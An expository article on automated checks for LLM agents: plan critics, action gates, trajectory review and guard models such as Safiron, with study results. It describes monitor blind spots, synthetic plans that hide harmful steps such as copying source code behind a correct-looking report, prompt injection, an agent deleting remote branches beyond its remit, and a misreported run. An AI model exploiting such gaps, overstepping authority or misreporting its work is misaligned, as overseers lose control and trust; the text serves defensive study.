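# Checking an LLM agent's actions before and after execution: plan critics, trajectory review and response-quality monitoring

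## Why an agent's actions are checked at several points

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, reading the result and deciding what to do next, until it has an answer for the user. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and repair software. Companies use others to serve customers, query databases and send email. These actions change things outside the conversation, sometimes permanently. A person could approve every action, but one task may involve hundreds, so developers have built automated checks to do most of the checking.

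A plan critic is a model or program that reviews the steps an agent intends to take, and can stop them or send them back before anything runs. An action gate allows or blocks a single proposed action just before it happens. Trajectory review assesses the record of a run as a whole, during the run or after it. Response-quality monitoring measures how good the agent's responses are over many users and weeks.

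Checks also differ in what they look for. They can assess safety (whether actions are harmful or unauthorised), efficiency (whether steps are wasted) or helpfulness (whether users get what they asked for, with a true account of it). A check that is good at assessing one of these can be poor at assessing another.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, and the model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. A tool call is one action on the outside world, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a database query or an email. The program carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user and requests no more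 calls. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. This minor repair takes five tool calls, and a larger job can take dozens. A developer can add an action gate at the point before a tool call runs, using code that intercepts the call. If this code rejects the call, the model receives the rejection instead of a result and usually tries something else.

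The trajectory is the record of the run: the request, the tool calls, their results and the final response. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Planning first, or one step at a time

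A plan is the sequence of steps an agent intends to take, written before it takes them, though not every agent produces one. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, write a plan as π = (a₁, …, aₙ), where each aᵢ is a specific action that the agent's tools allow.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contrasts two designs. In plan-then-execute, a planner model writes the full list of steps and an executor, often a smaller model or ordinary code, carries them out in order. In ReAct ("reason and act"), the model chooses one action and observes the result before choosing the next. A ReAct agent adapts immediately to unexpected results, but it has no plan for the whole task and can get stuck repeating a call that has already failed. It also needs a model call for every action. A plan-then-execute agent is cheaper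 over many steps and more predictable, but it will follow a wrong plan unless its developers have given it a way to replan.

Planning first also helps protect against prompt injection, in which web pages or documents contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. An agent that fixes its plan before reading such text will not add new actions in response to it. Del Rosario and colleagues point out that the protection is partial, since the hostile text can still be passed as data into a later planned step, such as the body of an email.

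In the plan-first design, a critic can inspect the plan before the executor starts. Del Rosario and colleagues call this critic a verifier and recommend giving it a different prompt or model from the planner's so that it does not repeat the planner's mistakes. In practice, the two designs blend. An executor may be a ReAct agent that works out the details of each step, and Codex has a built-in tool for updating its plan as it goes. Dantas and colleagues conclude that most deployed agents generate their plans in response to what they find. A critic that reviews such an agent's plan before execution can check only an outline, because the agent fills in the details later.

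### An example: cleaning up old branches

The following example is invented but based on a type of incident that has happened. Git, a program for tracking versions of code, stores parallel lines of work called branches. A branch can exist locally, on one programmer's machine, and remotely, on a shared server. A user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent plans to list the branches, pick the old ones, delete them locally and remotely, and report what it did.

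This run can go wrong in unrelated ways. The agent may delete branches from the shared server when the user meant only the local copies. That is a safety fault, because nobody authorised the deletion and colleagues may lose work. The agent may list the branches five times although the first listing held everything it needed. That is an efficiency fault, which wastes time and money but hurts nobody. Or the agent may delete twelve branches and report nine. That is a helpfulness fault even if all twelve deletions were proper, because the report misinforms the user about the state of the project.

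Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, describes the real incident. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. Anthropic points out that the request was vague, that the deletion was irreversible and that the user may have meant only local branches. It classes this as overeager behaviour, in which an agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. Such cases are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile.

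### Why approving each action by hand fails

Until August 2026, Claude Code's usual default was to ask before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announces an automated gate to replace most prompts, puts the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval.

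A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a perfect reviewer who saw 97 harmless requests in a hundred would approve those 97. The 39% does not show that people who read plans catch harm either, since a user may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast makes it hard to believe that users are simply indifferent to what the agent does. A plan appears once and describes the whole job, while permission prompts interrupt the job repeatedly and each covers only a small part of it.

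Anthropic was also promoting a product that removes permission prompts, so independent evidence matters. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Neither survey used a random sample, and people tend to overstate their care in such answers, so they probably pay less attention than these figures suggest.

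Behavioural evidence agrees with the self-reports. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's remit. In a controlled study for Anthropic, paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approval covers whatever code the script contains. In the branch example, a prompt might show the exact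 delete command and the branch name, but not that a colleague added work to that branch yesterday.

Many users turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 43% of active command-line users have written a rule that in practice allows almost anything, such as one that permits any Python program. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that automatic approval of all actions rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong.

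People focus their attention when they can. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. This is a reason to use escalation, in which automated checks handle most cases and a person reviews the few that deserve a careful look.

### Before execution, at each action, after the run

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe agent behaviour, and sorted them by when each check takes place, distinguishing three moments. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, mostly because each claim relies on one or two studies in a narrow domain. Their account of the three moments is better supported, because it follows from the information available at each one.

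Before execution, a check can examine the whole plan while every action can still be prevented. In the branch example, a plan critic can compare "delete them locally and remotely" with the user's words, find that the user never mentioned the server, and send the plan back. But it cannot check whether the agent will pick the right branches, because the agent has not listed them yet. This limit is common in the research. Of the 38 studies, 15 check before execution, and most of those assume a finite workflow that somebody specified in advance.

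A check run before each action has access to the exact command and the history so far. In the example, the gate receives the delete command with its twelve branch names and can block it, but it cannot undo what earlier calls have done. When it examines aᵢ, the agent has not yet generated aᵢ₊₁ to aₙ, so a series of steps that is harmful only in combination can pass because each step is harmless on its own. Inefficient steps pass for a similar reason. Listing branches is safe, so a gate that checks only for harm has no reason to block the fifth listing.

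Checks at these two moments are normally blocking, meaning the agent waits for the verdict. A check on the finished run can be asynchronous, so the agent or the user can carry on while the reviewer works. The reviewer then has the whole trajectory, including the result of every call and the final response. It can compare the nine reported deletions with the twelve in the record, but it can no longer prevent harm during the run. Dantas and colleagues consider this review useful for auditing and for learning from past runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of execution records, adds two other uses, recovery and tracing a failure to its origin in the agent's evidence, tools, memory or reasoning.

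The value of checking an action after it runs depends on whether the damage can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public interface were irreversible. A model labeled the calls from limited context, so the figure is rough. If it is approximately right, most mistakes can be repaired afterward, and blocking checks, which delay the agent, matter most for a small minority of calls. Deleting a remote branch may or may not be reversible, depending on whether someone still has a copy of the work.

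Response-quality monitoring examines many finished runs for changes that no single run reveals. If the share of branch reports that misstate the deletions rose from 2% one month to 4% the next, each faulty report would look like an isolated mistake, and the increase would be visible only when reports from both months were compared.

Inspecting only what an agent finally delivers can miss unsafe behavior. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a user's files and applications, 818 of 4,461 unsafe runs left no sign of the problem in the delivered result, and the agent completed the task in 810 of those. However, 97.74% of the unsafe runs left evidence at two or more stages. One check may therefore catch a fault that another misses, although two checks that rely on the same model may well miss the same faults.

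### Measuring how good a check is

Many of these checks are LLM judges, which are language models that grade a plan, an action, a trajectory or a response against a rubric, a written set of criteria. A rubric for the agent's closing report on the branches might require the report to list every deleted branch, specify which deletions were remote, and include nothing that did not happen. A judge that marks only the first two criteria as met returns a score of 2 out of 3.

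A judge can miss a harmful action or flag a good one. Suppose an action gate checks 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 are harmful, and flags 16 of the harmful calls and 49 of the 980 good ones. It has then missed 4 harmful calls and wrongly flagged 49 good ones.

- The false negative rate is the share of bad cases that the check lets through: 4 of 20, or 20%.
- Recall is one minus that rate, the share of bad cases that the check catches: 80%.
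- The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really bad: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

A stricter gate catches more harmful actions but also blocks more legitimate ones, so reducing one error rate usually increases the other. For the first version of its automated gate, Anthropic reported a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a false negative rate of 17% on real overeager actions. The second rate is based on only 52 actions, of which the gate missed about nine.

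None of these measures shows whether the agent still finishes its work. Dantas and colleagues measure this with the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. If an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks correctly but breaks a rule in 20 of those 70, its safe success rate is 50%. A gate that blocked every action would have perfect recall, but the safe success rate would be zero because the agent couldn't complete any tasks.

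Precision matters especially when a person reviews the flagged cases, because it falls as harm becomes rarer. If, for illustration, one tool call in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 calls include 100 harmful ones. At Anthropic's two error rates, the gate catches 83 of these and also flags about 400 of the 99,900 good calls, so its precision is roughly 17%. A person reviewing every flag would read about 480 cases instead of 100,000, but about five out of six would be false alarms, and the reviewer could fall back into the habit of clicking "approve".

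## Reviewing a plan for errors and wasted steps

The widely used coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before it edits anything. *Waypoint* (2026) explains that the developer can see which files the agent intends to change and how, and can correct the plan first. A plan critic reviews the plan when no person will read it. Some plan critics are safety classifiers that screen for harm, but most others look for mistakes that would make the task fail and steps that would waste time.

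### What a plan critic checks

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, published the full instructions for one such critic. Their benchmark suite, AgentCARD, tests teams of planner and executor models, and in one version a verifier reviews the plan in between. The verifier receives the user's request, a list of the available tools and the plan, and its prompt contains three questions:

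- Completeness: does at least one step deal with each part of the request?
- Executability: does each step name a specific tool and give it specific inputs, or are there blanks that the executor has no way of filling?
- Dependencies: when a step uses the result of an earlier one, does the earlier step really produce it?

The verifier returns either an approval or a request for revision, with a list of missing parts, blocked steps and broken links. For a revision, the planner rewrites the plan using this feedback. The loop repeats at most twice.

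Some critics also check preconditions, the conditions that must hold before an action can work. For example, a file must exist before a program can copy it. Others look for redundant steps, meaning any step the plan could omit and still reach its goal.

Developers also have to decide how much power to give the critic. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* documents a critic that sorts its objections into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. The main agent decides what to do about each objection, so even a "blocking" issue does not stop it. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, argue that ordinary program code should enforce the verdict so that the model cannot continue past a rejection. In their design, an agent that has used up its permitted revisions declines the task and reports which check failed.

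### Reviewing the branch-cleaning plan

The agent in the branch example planned to list the branches, pick the old ones, delete them locally and remotely, and report what it did. Applying the AgentCARD questions to this plan by hand gives mixed results.

The plan passes the completeness check because the request has only one part and the deletion step covers it. The check tests only whether the plan does everything the user wanted, so it misses steps the user may not have wanted, such as the deletion from the shared server. A critic that checked whether the goal needs each step would have a reason to object, since the user might have meant only the local copies.

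The plan fails on executability because "Pick the old ones" contains no rule for deciding which branches are old, and AgentCARD's planner is supposed to leave the executor no such decisions. The missing branch names are not a fault, because the executor will get them from the listing. The dependencies hold for the same reason.

Checking preconditions could find another fault. Suppose that, according to its description, the delete tool fails on the branch the programmer is currently using. The plan does not exclude that branch.

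The planner might respond with this revision:

1. List the local branches with the date of the last change to each.
2. Select those that nobody has changed for 90 days, leaving out the one in use.
3. Delete them locally.
4. List the local branches again.
5. Report the names that have disappeared.

Every step is now concrete, and the AgentCARD questions reveal no further problems. The agent needs the second listing to confirm what it deleted, so a critic would be wrong to flag it as redundant.

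Still, the planner made up the 90 days. The user has not told either model what "old" means, so more rounds between them cannot settle it, but one question to the user could. The critic also cannot predict that the agent will repeat the first listing five times during the run, because the repetition is not in the plan.

### The judge-planner loop

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, give a formal account of critique and revision. Their plans are sequences of household actions, such as picking up a plate or switching on a microwave. One model, the judge, receives a goal g and a plan π and returns a set of critiques C:

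J(g, π) = C, where each critique has the form (i, type, reason).

Here i is the position of the action in the plan, and the type is either REMOVE or MISSING. The reason is an explanation in ordinary language. In a cooking task, the critique (3, REMOVE, "cooking does not require the remote control") is an objection to the third action. Actions that contradict earlier ones also fall under REMOVE. A planner model then applies the critiques to produce a new plan:

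P(π, C) = π′

A full round is the composed operator V = P ∘ J, meaning P after J. Written out, V(g, π) = P(π, J(g, π)). The algorithm repeats this round as follows:

1. The judge goes through the current plan line by line and returns its critiques.
2. If there are none, the loop ends and the current plan is the result.
3. Otherwise the planner removes or adds actions, the program renumbers them, and the judge reads the new version.
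4. After five rounds the loop ends with the latest version, even if the judge still has objections.

Ending with an unapproved plan is acceptable when the purpose is to clean up data, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that is about to delete something.

The goal of the procedure is the shortest plan that still achieves g, so it covers both success and efficiency. To argue that the loop makes progress towards this goal, Hariharan and colleagues write E(π) for the number of errors in a plan and assume that a round does not increase it on average:

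𝔼[E(V(π))] ≤ E(π)

They then state that the expected number of errors shrinks by at least a fixed fraction δ each round, where δ is greater than zero. If δ were one half, a plan with eight errors would have, on average, at most four after one round, two after the next and one after that. But this claim does not follow from the assumption, because a loop that never changed anything would satisfy the assumption without removing any errors. The assumption could also be false, because a judge that objects to good actions can cause the planner to delete them.

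Hariharan and colleagues measured how soon the plans stopped changing. After one round, 62% of the sequences needed no further modification, rising to 89% after two rounds and 96.5% after three. These numbers help set a limit on the loop, since rounds four and five affected only 3.5% of sequences. They do not show that the settled plans were correct, because the loop ends when the judge returns no critiques, which can also happen when it misses a plan's faults.

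### How the judges did on household tasks

Hariharan and colleagues measured how many faults the judges missed by comparing the judges' critiques with human labels. They used 100 episodes from TEACh, a dataset of household tasks that people carried out in a simulator. The episodes covered 15 kinds of task and contained 1,408 actions. Four models each served as judge, and each judge also worked in the loop with each of the four models as planner. The ranges in the table cover each judge's four pairings.

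| Judge | Recall, single pass | Precision, single pass | Recall, loop | Precision, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
| Rule-based baseline | 22% | 71% | not reported | not reported |

Even the weakest model found about three times as many errors as the rules did. Looping helped less consistently. Hariharan and colleagues conclude that it adds 5 to 10% to recall without a loss of precision, which is roughly right for Gemini 2.5. However, o4-mini gained recall while its precision fell with every planner, and DeepSeek-R1's recall did not rise with any planner. When DeepSeek-R1's plans stopped changing, about a third of the errors were still undetected.

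The judges caught local mistakes well, such as switching off a microwave that was never on, or slicing bread and then failing to assemble the sandwich. They tended to miss waste spread over a long sequence, such as picking up an object early and using it much later. They also flagged correct steps as errors. In one episode, a person setting a table put down a plate, then picked up and placed another one. The judge flagged the second pick-up as a repetition because it had only the text, which described both actions the same way.

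All of this is indirect evidence about live agents, because the study cleaned up recordings of human actions. People in a simulator make different mistakes from a model planning in advance. For example, they are unlikely to call a tool that does not exist. The study also scores the judges against human labels and does not report whether a robot following the revised sequences would complete more tasks.

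### Whether plan review helps agents finish tasks

In August 2025, Google added a critic for finished code to its coding agent Jules, a working product. According to Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, this critic points out faults but leaves Jules to fix them, and can review the result repeatedly until it finds no more. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), published in January, describes a critic for plans. Before Jules runs any code, the Planning Critic examines every plan that will go ahead without human approval. Google reports that this reduced task failure rates by 9.5% but made the planning phase slightly longer.

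This is the most realistic of the results because it concerns a deployed agent, but it is hard to interpret. The announcement does not describe the tasks, how many there were or how Google measured failure. It is also unclear whether the 9.5% reduction is relative or in percentage points. If Jules had previously failed on 20% of tasks, its failure rate would fall to 18.1% in the first case and 10.5% in the second.

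Jiang and colleagues tested plan review on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tool use. A team with GLM-5.1 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor succeeded on 69.9% of tasks, and on 83.8% when GPT-5.4 reviewed the plans. The best team without a verifier, in which GPT-5.4 wrote the plans itself, succeeded on 80.4%. The verifier therefore improved this pair's success rate by 13.9 points, but put it only 3.4 points ahead of the best alternative. The team with the verifier also cost slightly less than that alternative, $0.039 per task against $0.042, because GPT-5.4 used less computation to review a short plan than to write one.

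The paper reports that adding a verifier improves accuracy by up to 9.4% over the strongest two-role team. This figure comes from FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial documents, where a verifier raised one pair of models from 53.3% to 62.7%, a gain of 9.4 percentage points. But another two-role team in the paper scored 60.0% on FinanceBench, so the gain over the best two-role team was 2.7 points. Most scores in the study have a margin of error of two to three points, so the 2.7-point gain is weak evidence.

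Adding a verifier can also lower accuracy. When GPT-5.4 planned and the weaker planner GLM-5.1 reviewed its work, accuracy on MCP-Atlas fell from 80.4% to 75.3%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth having only if it could write a better plan than the planner. They tested few combinations of planner and verifier, but the conclusion fits their results.

Reviewing a plan takes little compute compared with running the task. In the FinanceBench experiment, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens (fragments of words) per task, while the executor read 239,071 because it had to reread the growing record of tool results at every turn.

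### Why the verifier approves by default

AgentCARD's prompt instructs the verifier to approve any plan that could plausibly work, and to request a revision only for a specific defect that a different plan would fix. The verifier may not object to style or to a lack of exhaustive checking. Jiang and colleagues explain these limits by citing Huang and colleagues, who found that language models asked to correct themselves tend to report problems that are not there.

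A critic's false objections matter because the planner may spoil a good plan by acting on them. Suppose that 80 of 100 plans would work, and that revision repairs two thirds of the bad plans it changes but spoils half of the good ones. A strict critic flags 15 bad plans and 20 good ones. Revision repairs 10 and spoils 10, so 80 plans still work. A more lenient critic flags 9 bad plans and 2 good ones. Revision repairs 6 and spoils 1, so 85 plans work. The lenient critic is more useful here even though it has lower recall.

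The numbers in that example are invented, and Jiang and colleagues do not report a test of their verifier without the instruction. But other experiments confirm that review can make good plans worse. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, used GPT-4o with three planning methods on four sets of requests and allowed one revision of each plan. They counted a plan as correct if it had the same tools and connections as a reference plan. When the model revised its own plans without a specific diagnosis, accuracy fell in all twelve combinations of method and request set. Comments from a separate LLM reviewer lowered accuracy in nine combinations and raised it in three.

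Plan accuracy fell most on everyday tasks such as searching and shopping. With the simplest planning method, 72.8% of the original plans were correct, compared with 48.2% after self-revision and 46.8% after comments from the LLM reviewer. The choice of tools hardly changed, but the connections between steps became much less accurate, so the revisions had mostly rearranged plans that already used the right tools. These figures probably overstate the harm, because a working plan that differs from the reference counts as wrong.

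It was safer to use a simple rule, which allows a connection between two steps only if the first tool produces a type of output that the next tool accepts (out(t₁) ∩ in(t₂) ≠ ∅). For instance, a tool that produces text cannot feed a tool that accepts only images. Asking GPT-4o to repair the connections that broke this rule raised accuracy in six of the twelve combinations and lowered it in none. However, the rule does not detect when a plan swaps a poster and a chart, because both are images.

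Hao and colleagues built their own verifier to catch faults like this, using a graph neural network, a model that processes items together with the links between them. They trained it on correct plans that they had damaged by swapping tools or deleting steps. The network scores the whole plan and marks the risky parts, and GPT-4o may edit only those. The system keeps the revision only if it scores higher than the original. This method raised accuracy in all twelve combinations, including an increase from 72.8% to 78.8% on the everyday tasks, where the LLM reviewers had made plans much worse. Hao and colleagues compared the plans with references and did not run them, so it is still unknown whether agents would complete more tasks.

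### Self-critique and outside critics

The simplest option is to have the model that wrote the plan critique it, but it may repeat the mistake it made while planning. Early experiments by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave discouraging results on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build a specified stack. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the Kambhampati group's 2024 results, GPT-4 solved 40% of the puzzles without critique, 55% with its own critique and 87% with feedback from a program that checks plans exactly. In a version with misleading names for the actions, self-critique reduced the success rate from 4% to zero. A 2023 study by Kambhampati's group had already found that the model accepted many wrong plans.

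Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results with models from October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of similar Blocksworld puzzles at the first attempt and 85.5% after up to ten rounds of critique and revision. When it wrote five critiques each round and followed the majority, it solved 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with an exact checker. In Logistics, a task of routing packages between cities, self-critique raised success from 60.7% to 93.2%. The gains were smaller on harder problems, and a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld.

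The improvement depended heavily on the instructions. Bohnet and colleagues gave the model the formal rules of the puzzle and told it to do the following for each action in turn:

1. Look up the preconditions of the action.
2. Check whether they hold in the current state.
3. Apply the action and write down the new state.

In Blocksworld, an agent can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Whether this precondition holds at step six depends on the first five moves, so a critic must track the state to check it reliably. On a set of 1,000 puzzles, the full instructions raised success from about 56% to 79.5%. Without the three-step procedure, success reached only 64.0%. When the researchers also removed the instruction to verify each action, it reached 57.5%, barely above the starting point. A general request to check the plan therefore helped very little, even though the same model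 could check it when given a procedure.

The most common remaining error was accepting a wrong plan, and the model rarely rejected a correct one. AgentCARD's prompt is designed to prevent the opposite problem, over-flagging, so this result suggests that critics should not approve by default on every task. Where a task has explicit preconditions, it makes more sense to require the critic to check them before approving a plan.

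*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) confirms the importance of preconditions but is less encouraging about critics. It tested models on 50 tasks described in ordinary language, including puzzles, deliveries and the assignment of hospital beds. A program checked every action against a formal description of the task that the models could not see. Between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks, depending on the prompting method, contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, and these plans made up 89% of the failures.

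In the same study, a critic hardly reduced these errors. The critic was a separate call to the agent's own model that reviewed each action or final submission just before the agent carried it out. Violated preconditions ended 67% of runs on solvable tasks without the critic and 66% with it. The share of runs that exhausted their budget rose from 0.6% to 15.0% with the critic, because every rejected proposal used up one of the agent's permitted calls. Agents recognised 5 of 40 impossible tasks without the critic and none with it.

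These results are compatible with those of Bohnet and colleagues, because the critic worked from the history of the run, could not query the current state, and reviewed single proposals during a run instead of a whole plan beforehand. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested self-review of whole plans, but they restricted it to names and formatting, and it never improved on a direct answer by more than five points. Both studies used models from 2024 or early 2025 that had no special training in long reasoning. Newer models may well track a sequence of states better.

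Using a different model as the critic is a common remedy, and AgentCARD compares it directly with self-review. With GLM-5.1 as planner, self-review raised accuracy on MCP-Atlas from 69.9% to 74.5%, while review by GPT-5.4 raised it to 83.8%. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own plans, accuracy stayed at 80.4% and the cost rose by about two thirds. GPT-5.4 was also the better planner, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of a different critic from that of a stronger one.

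GitHub made the same choice for Rubber Duck, an experimental critic it released in April 2026 for its command-line coding agent. The company argues that a model reviewing its own work still has the blind spots it got from training. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, pairing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the critic found that a proposed scheduler would start and then exit immediately without running any jobs. Because Rubber Duck reviews code and tests as well as plans, the result is weaker evidence for plan review than for second opinions in general. GitHub also does not report how Sonnet would have done with a critic from its own family.

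Rules can take over part of the work from any of these models. In a pilot by Afoud and Wu, rule-based checks made eight of the nine corrections without extra model calls. The pilot used only five questions and one small model, so it shows little beyond the idea being workable. The larger difficulty is that a program can check a precondition only if somebody has written it down. This is practical in Blocksworld, which has a handful of fully defined actions, but a tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything, and its description will rarely list the conditions under which each command fails. For such tools, the critic has to rely on what a language model has learned about the command, or the agent has to inspect the real system before it commits to a plan.

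## Reviewing a plan for harm

A plan can be complete, concrete and efficient and still do damage. Suppose the branch-cleaning agent plans to delete every branch on the shared server that nobody has changed for 90 days. Every step names a tool, every input will be available and no step is redundant, so a critic that checks only for errors and waste would pass the plan. But the deletions could destroy the work of colleagues whom the user never mentioned.

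Some dangers come only from a combination of steps. Deleting either a programmer's local branch or the server's copy does little harm while the other remains, but a plan that deletes both may remove the last copy. An action gate with access to the history could stop the second deletion, but only after the first has run, whereas a plan critic can flag the problem before either runs.

Reviewing the full list of steps also shows what is missing. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that most guard models check whether an agent is doing something forbidden, although an agent can also cause harm by failing to do something it should. For example, if a company requires a backup before any deletion, a plan that skips the backup breaks the rule even though it contains no forbidden step. A reviewer can detect the omission only by looking at the whole plan.

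Developers can check a plan for harm by training a model on examples of harmful plans, or by writing a policy as a formal rule and having a program test the plan against it.

### Safiron, a model trained on harmful plans

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Their system consists of an adapter and a reviewing model called Safiron.

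Agents write plans in many layouts, such as numbered steps, bullet points, XML or JSON, so the adapter converts each plan into the same format, a list of actions followed by the agent's response. Huang and colleagues trained it on 3,152 examples in ten layouts. A script produced exact versions, and a language model then added realistic flaws such as inconsistent indentation and missing fields. In a separate test, the adapter also handled two layouts it had not been trained on.

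Safiron receives the converted plan, the user's request and a description of the environment. It returns three things:

- a verdict, either harmless or risky;
- for a risky plan, one of eight categories of risk;
- a short explanation.

The categories are privacy violations, financial loss, misinformation or unsafe content, disrupted services, unintended or unauthorised actions, attacks from outside, discrimination, and lack of accountability. For the branch plan, a good output would be "risky", the category "unintended or unauthorised actions", and a sentence explaining that the user did not ask the agent to delete anything from the shared server.

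### How the training plans are made

Records of real harmful plans are rare and seldom public, so Huang and colleagues built a data engine, AuraGen, to generate examples. A language model is given a description of an environment and its tools, and writes a user request and a harmless plan to fulfill it. A model then picks a risk category and alters the plan in one of four ways. In the table, a prime marks a harmful replacement.

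| Alteration | Resulting plan | What Safiron should learn |
|---|---|---|
| One step changes | a₁, …, aᵢ′, …, aₙ | To check every step, since one bad action can hide in a good plan |
| Several consecutive steps change | a₁, …, aᵢ′, …, aⱼ′, …, aₙ | To connect steps that do harm together |
| The plan gets a new ending | a₁, …, aₖ, then a new harmful sequence | To notice when a plan abandons the user's goal |
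| The middle changes but the last step stays | a₁, …, aₖ, a harmful sequence, aₙ | Not to trust a plan because it ends correctly |

The last alteration imitates deception. In the branch example, the altered plan might copy the company's source code to an outside server and then finish, as expected, by reporting the deleted branches. A reviewer that compared only the final step with the request would miss the copying.

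Altering a plan can make it incoherent. If the new step deletes the payment records, a later step that updates balances from them can no longer work. Safiron might then learn to spot broken plans instead of harmful ones. AuraGen therefore includes a scoring model that rates each altered plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the later steps still make sense and whether the harm matches its category. A simple classifier uses the scores to keep or discard the plan. In a trial with 4,000 examples, this filter raised Safiron's accuracy in naming the category from 55.6% to 60.2%, but hardly affected how many risky plans Safiron caught.

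### Imitation, then reward

Huang and colleagues started from Ministral 8B, a small open model, and trained it in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers in AuraGen's examples. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each:

- 1 for passing a harmless plan, or for flagging a risky plan with the right category;
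- 0.5 for flagging a risky plan with the wrong category;
- 0 for missing a risky plan or flagging a harmless one.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same plan. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to a risky plan earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the fully correct answer more likely and the answer that missed the risk less likely, while the probability of the two answers with the wrong category stays roughly the same.

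Giving half credit for a wrong category also affects when the model should flag a plan. Let p be the probability that the plan is risky. Passing it earns 1 − p on average. Flagging it earns p if the model knows the category, so flagging is better when p is above one half. If the model is sure to get the category wrong, flagging earns only p/2 and is better when p is above two thirds. The reward thus discourages flagging plans on vague suspicion. It does not score the explanation, because grading explanations during training would have been too expensive.

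Reinforcement learning raised the share of risky plans that Safiron caught from 93.9% to 97.3%, and its category accuracy from 56.6% to 64.6%. Overall accuracy fell from 95.6% to 94.9%, which implies that false alarms roughly doubled, from about 3% of harmless plans to about 7%. The training data, which had four harmful plans for every harmless one, may be partly responsible. Huang and colleagues chose this ratio because it improved detection far more than adding data did, but it also biases the model towards predicting harm, since harmful plans are less common in use.

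### Testing Safiron on Pre-Exec Bench

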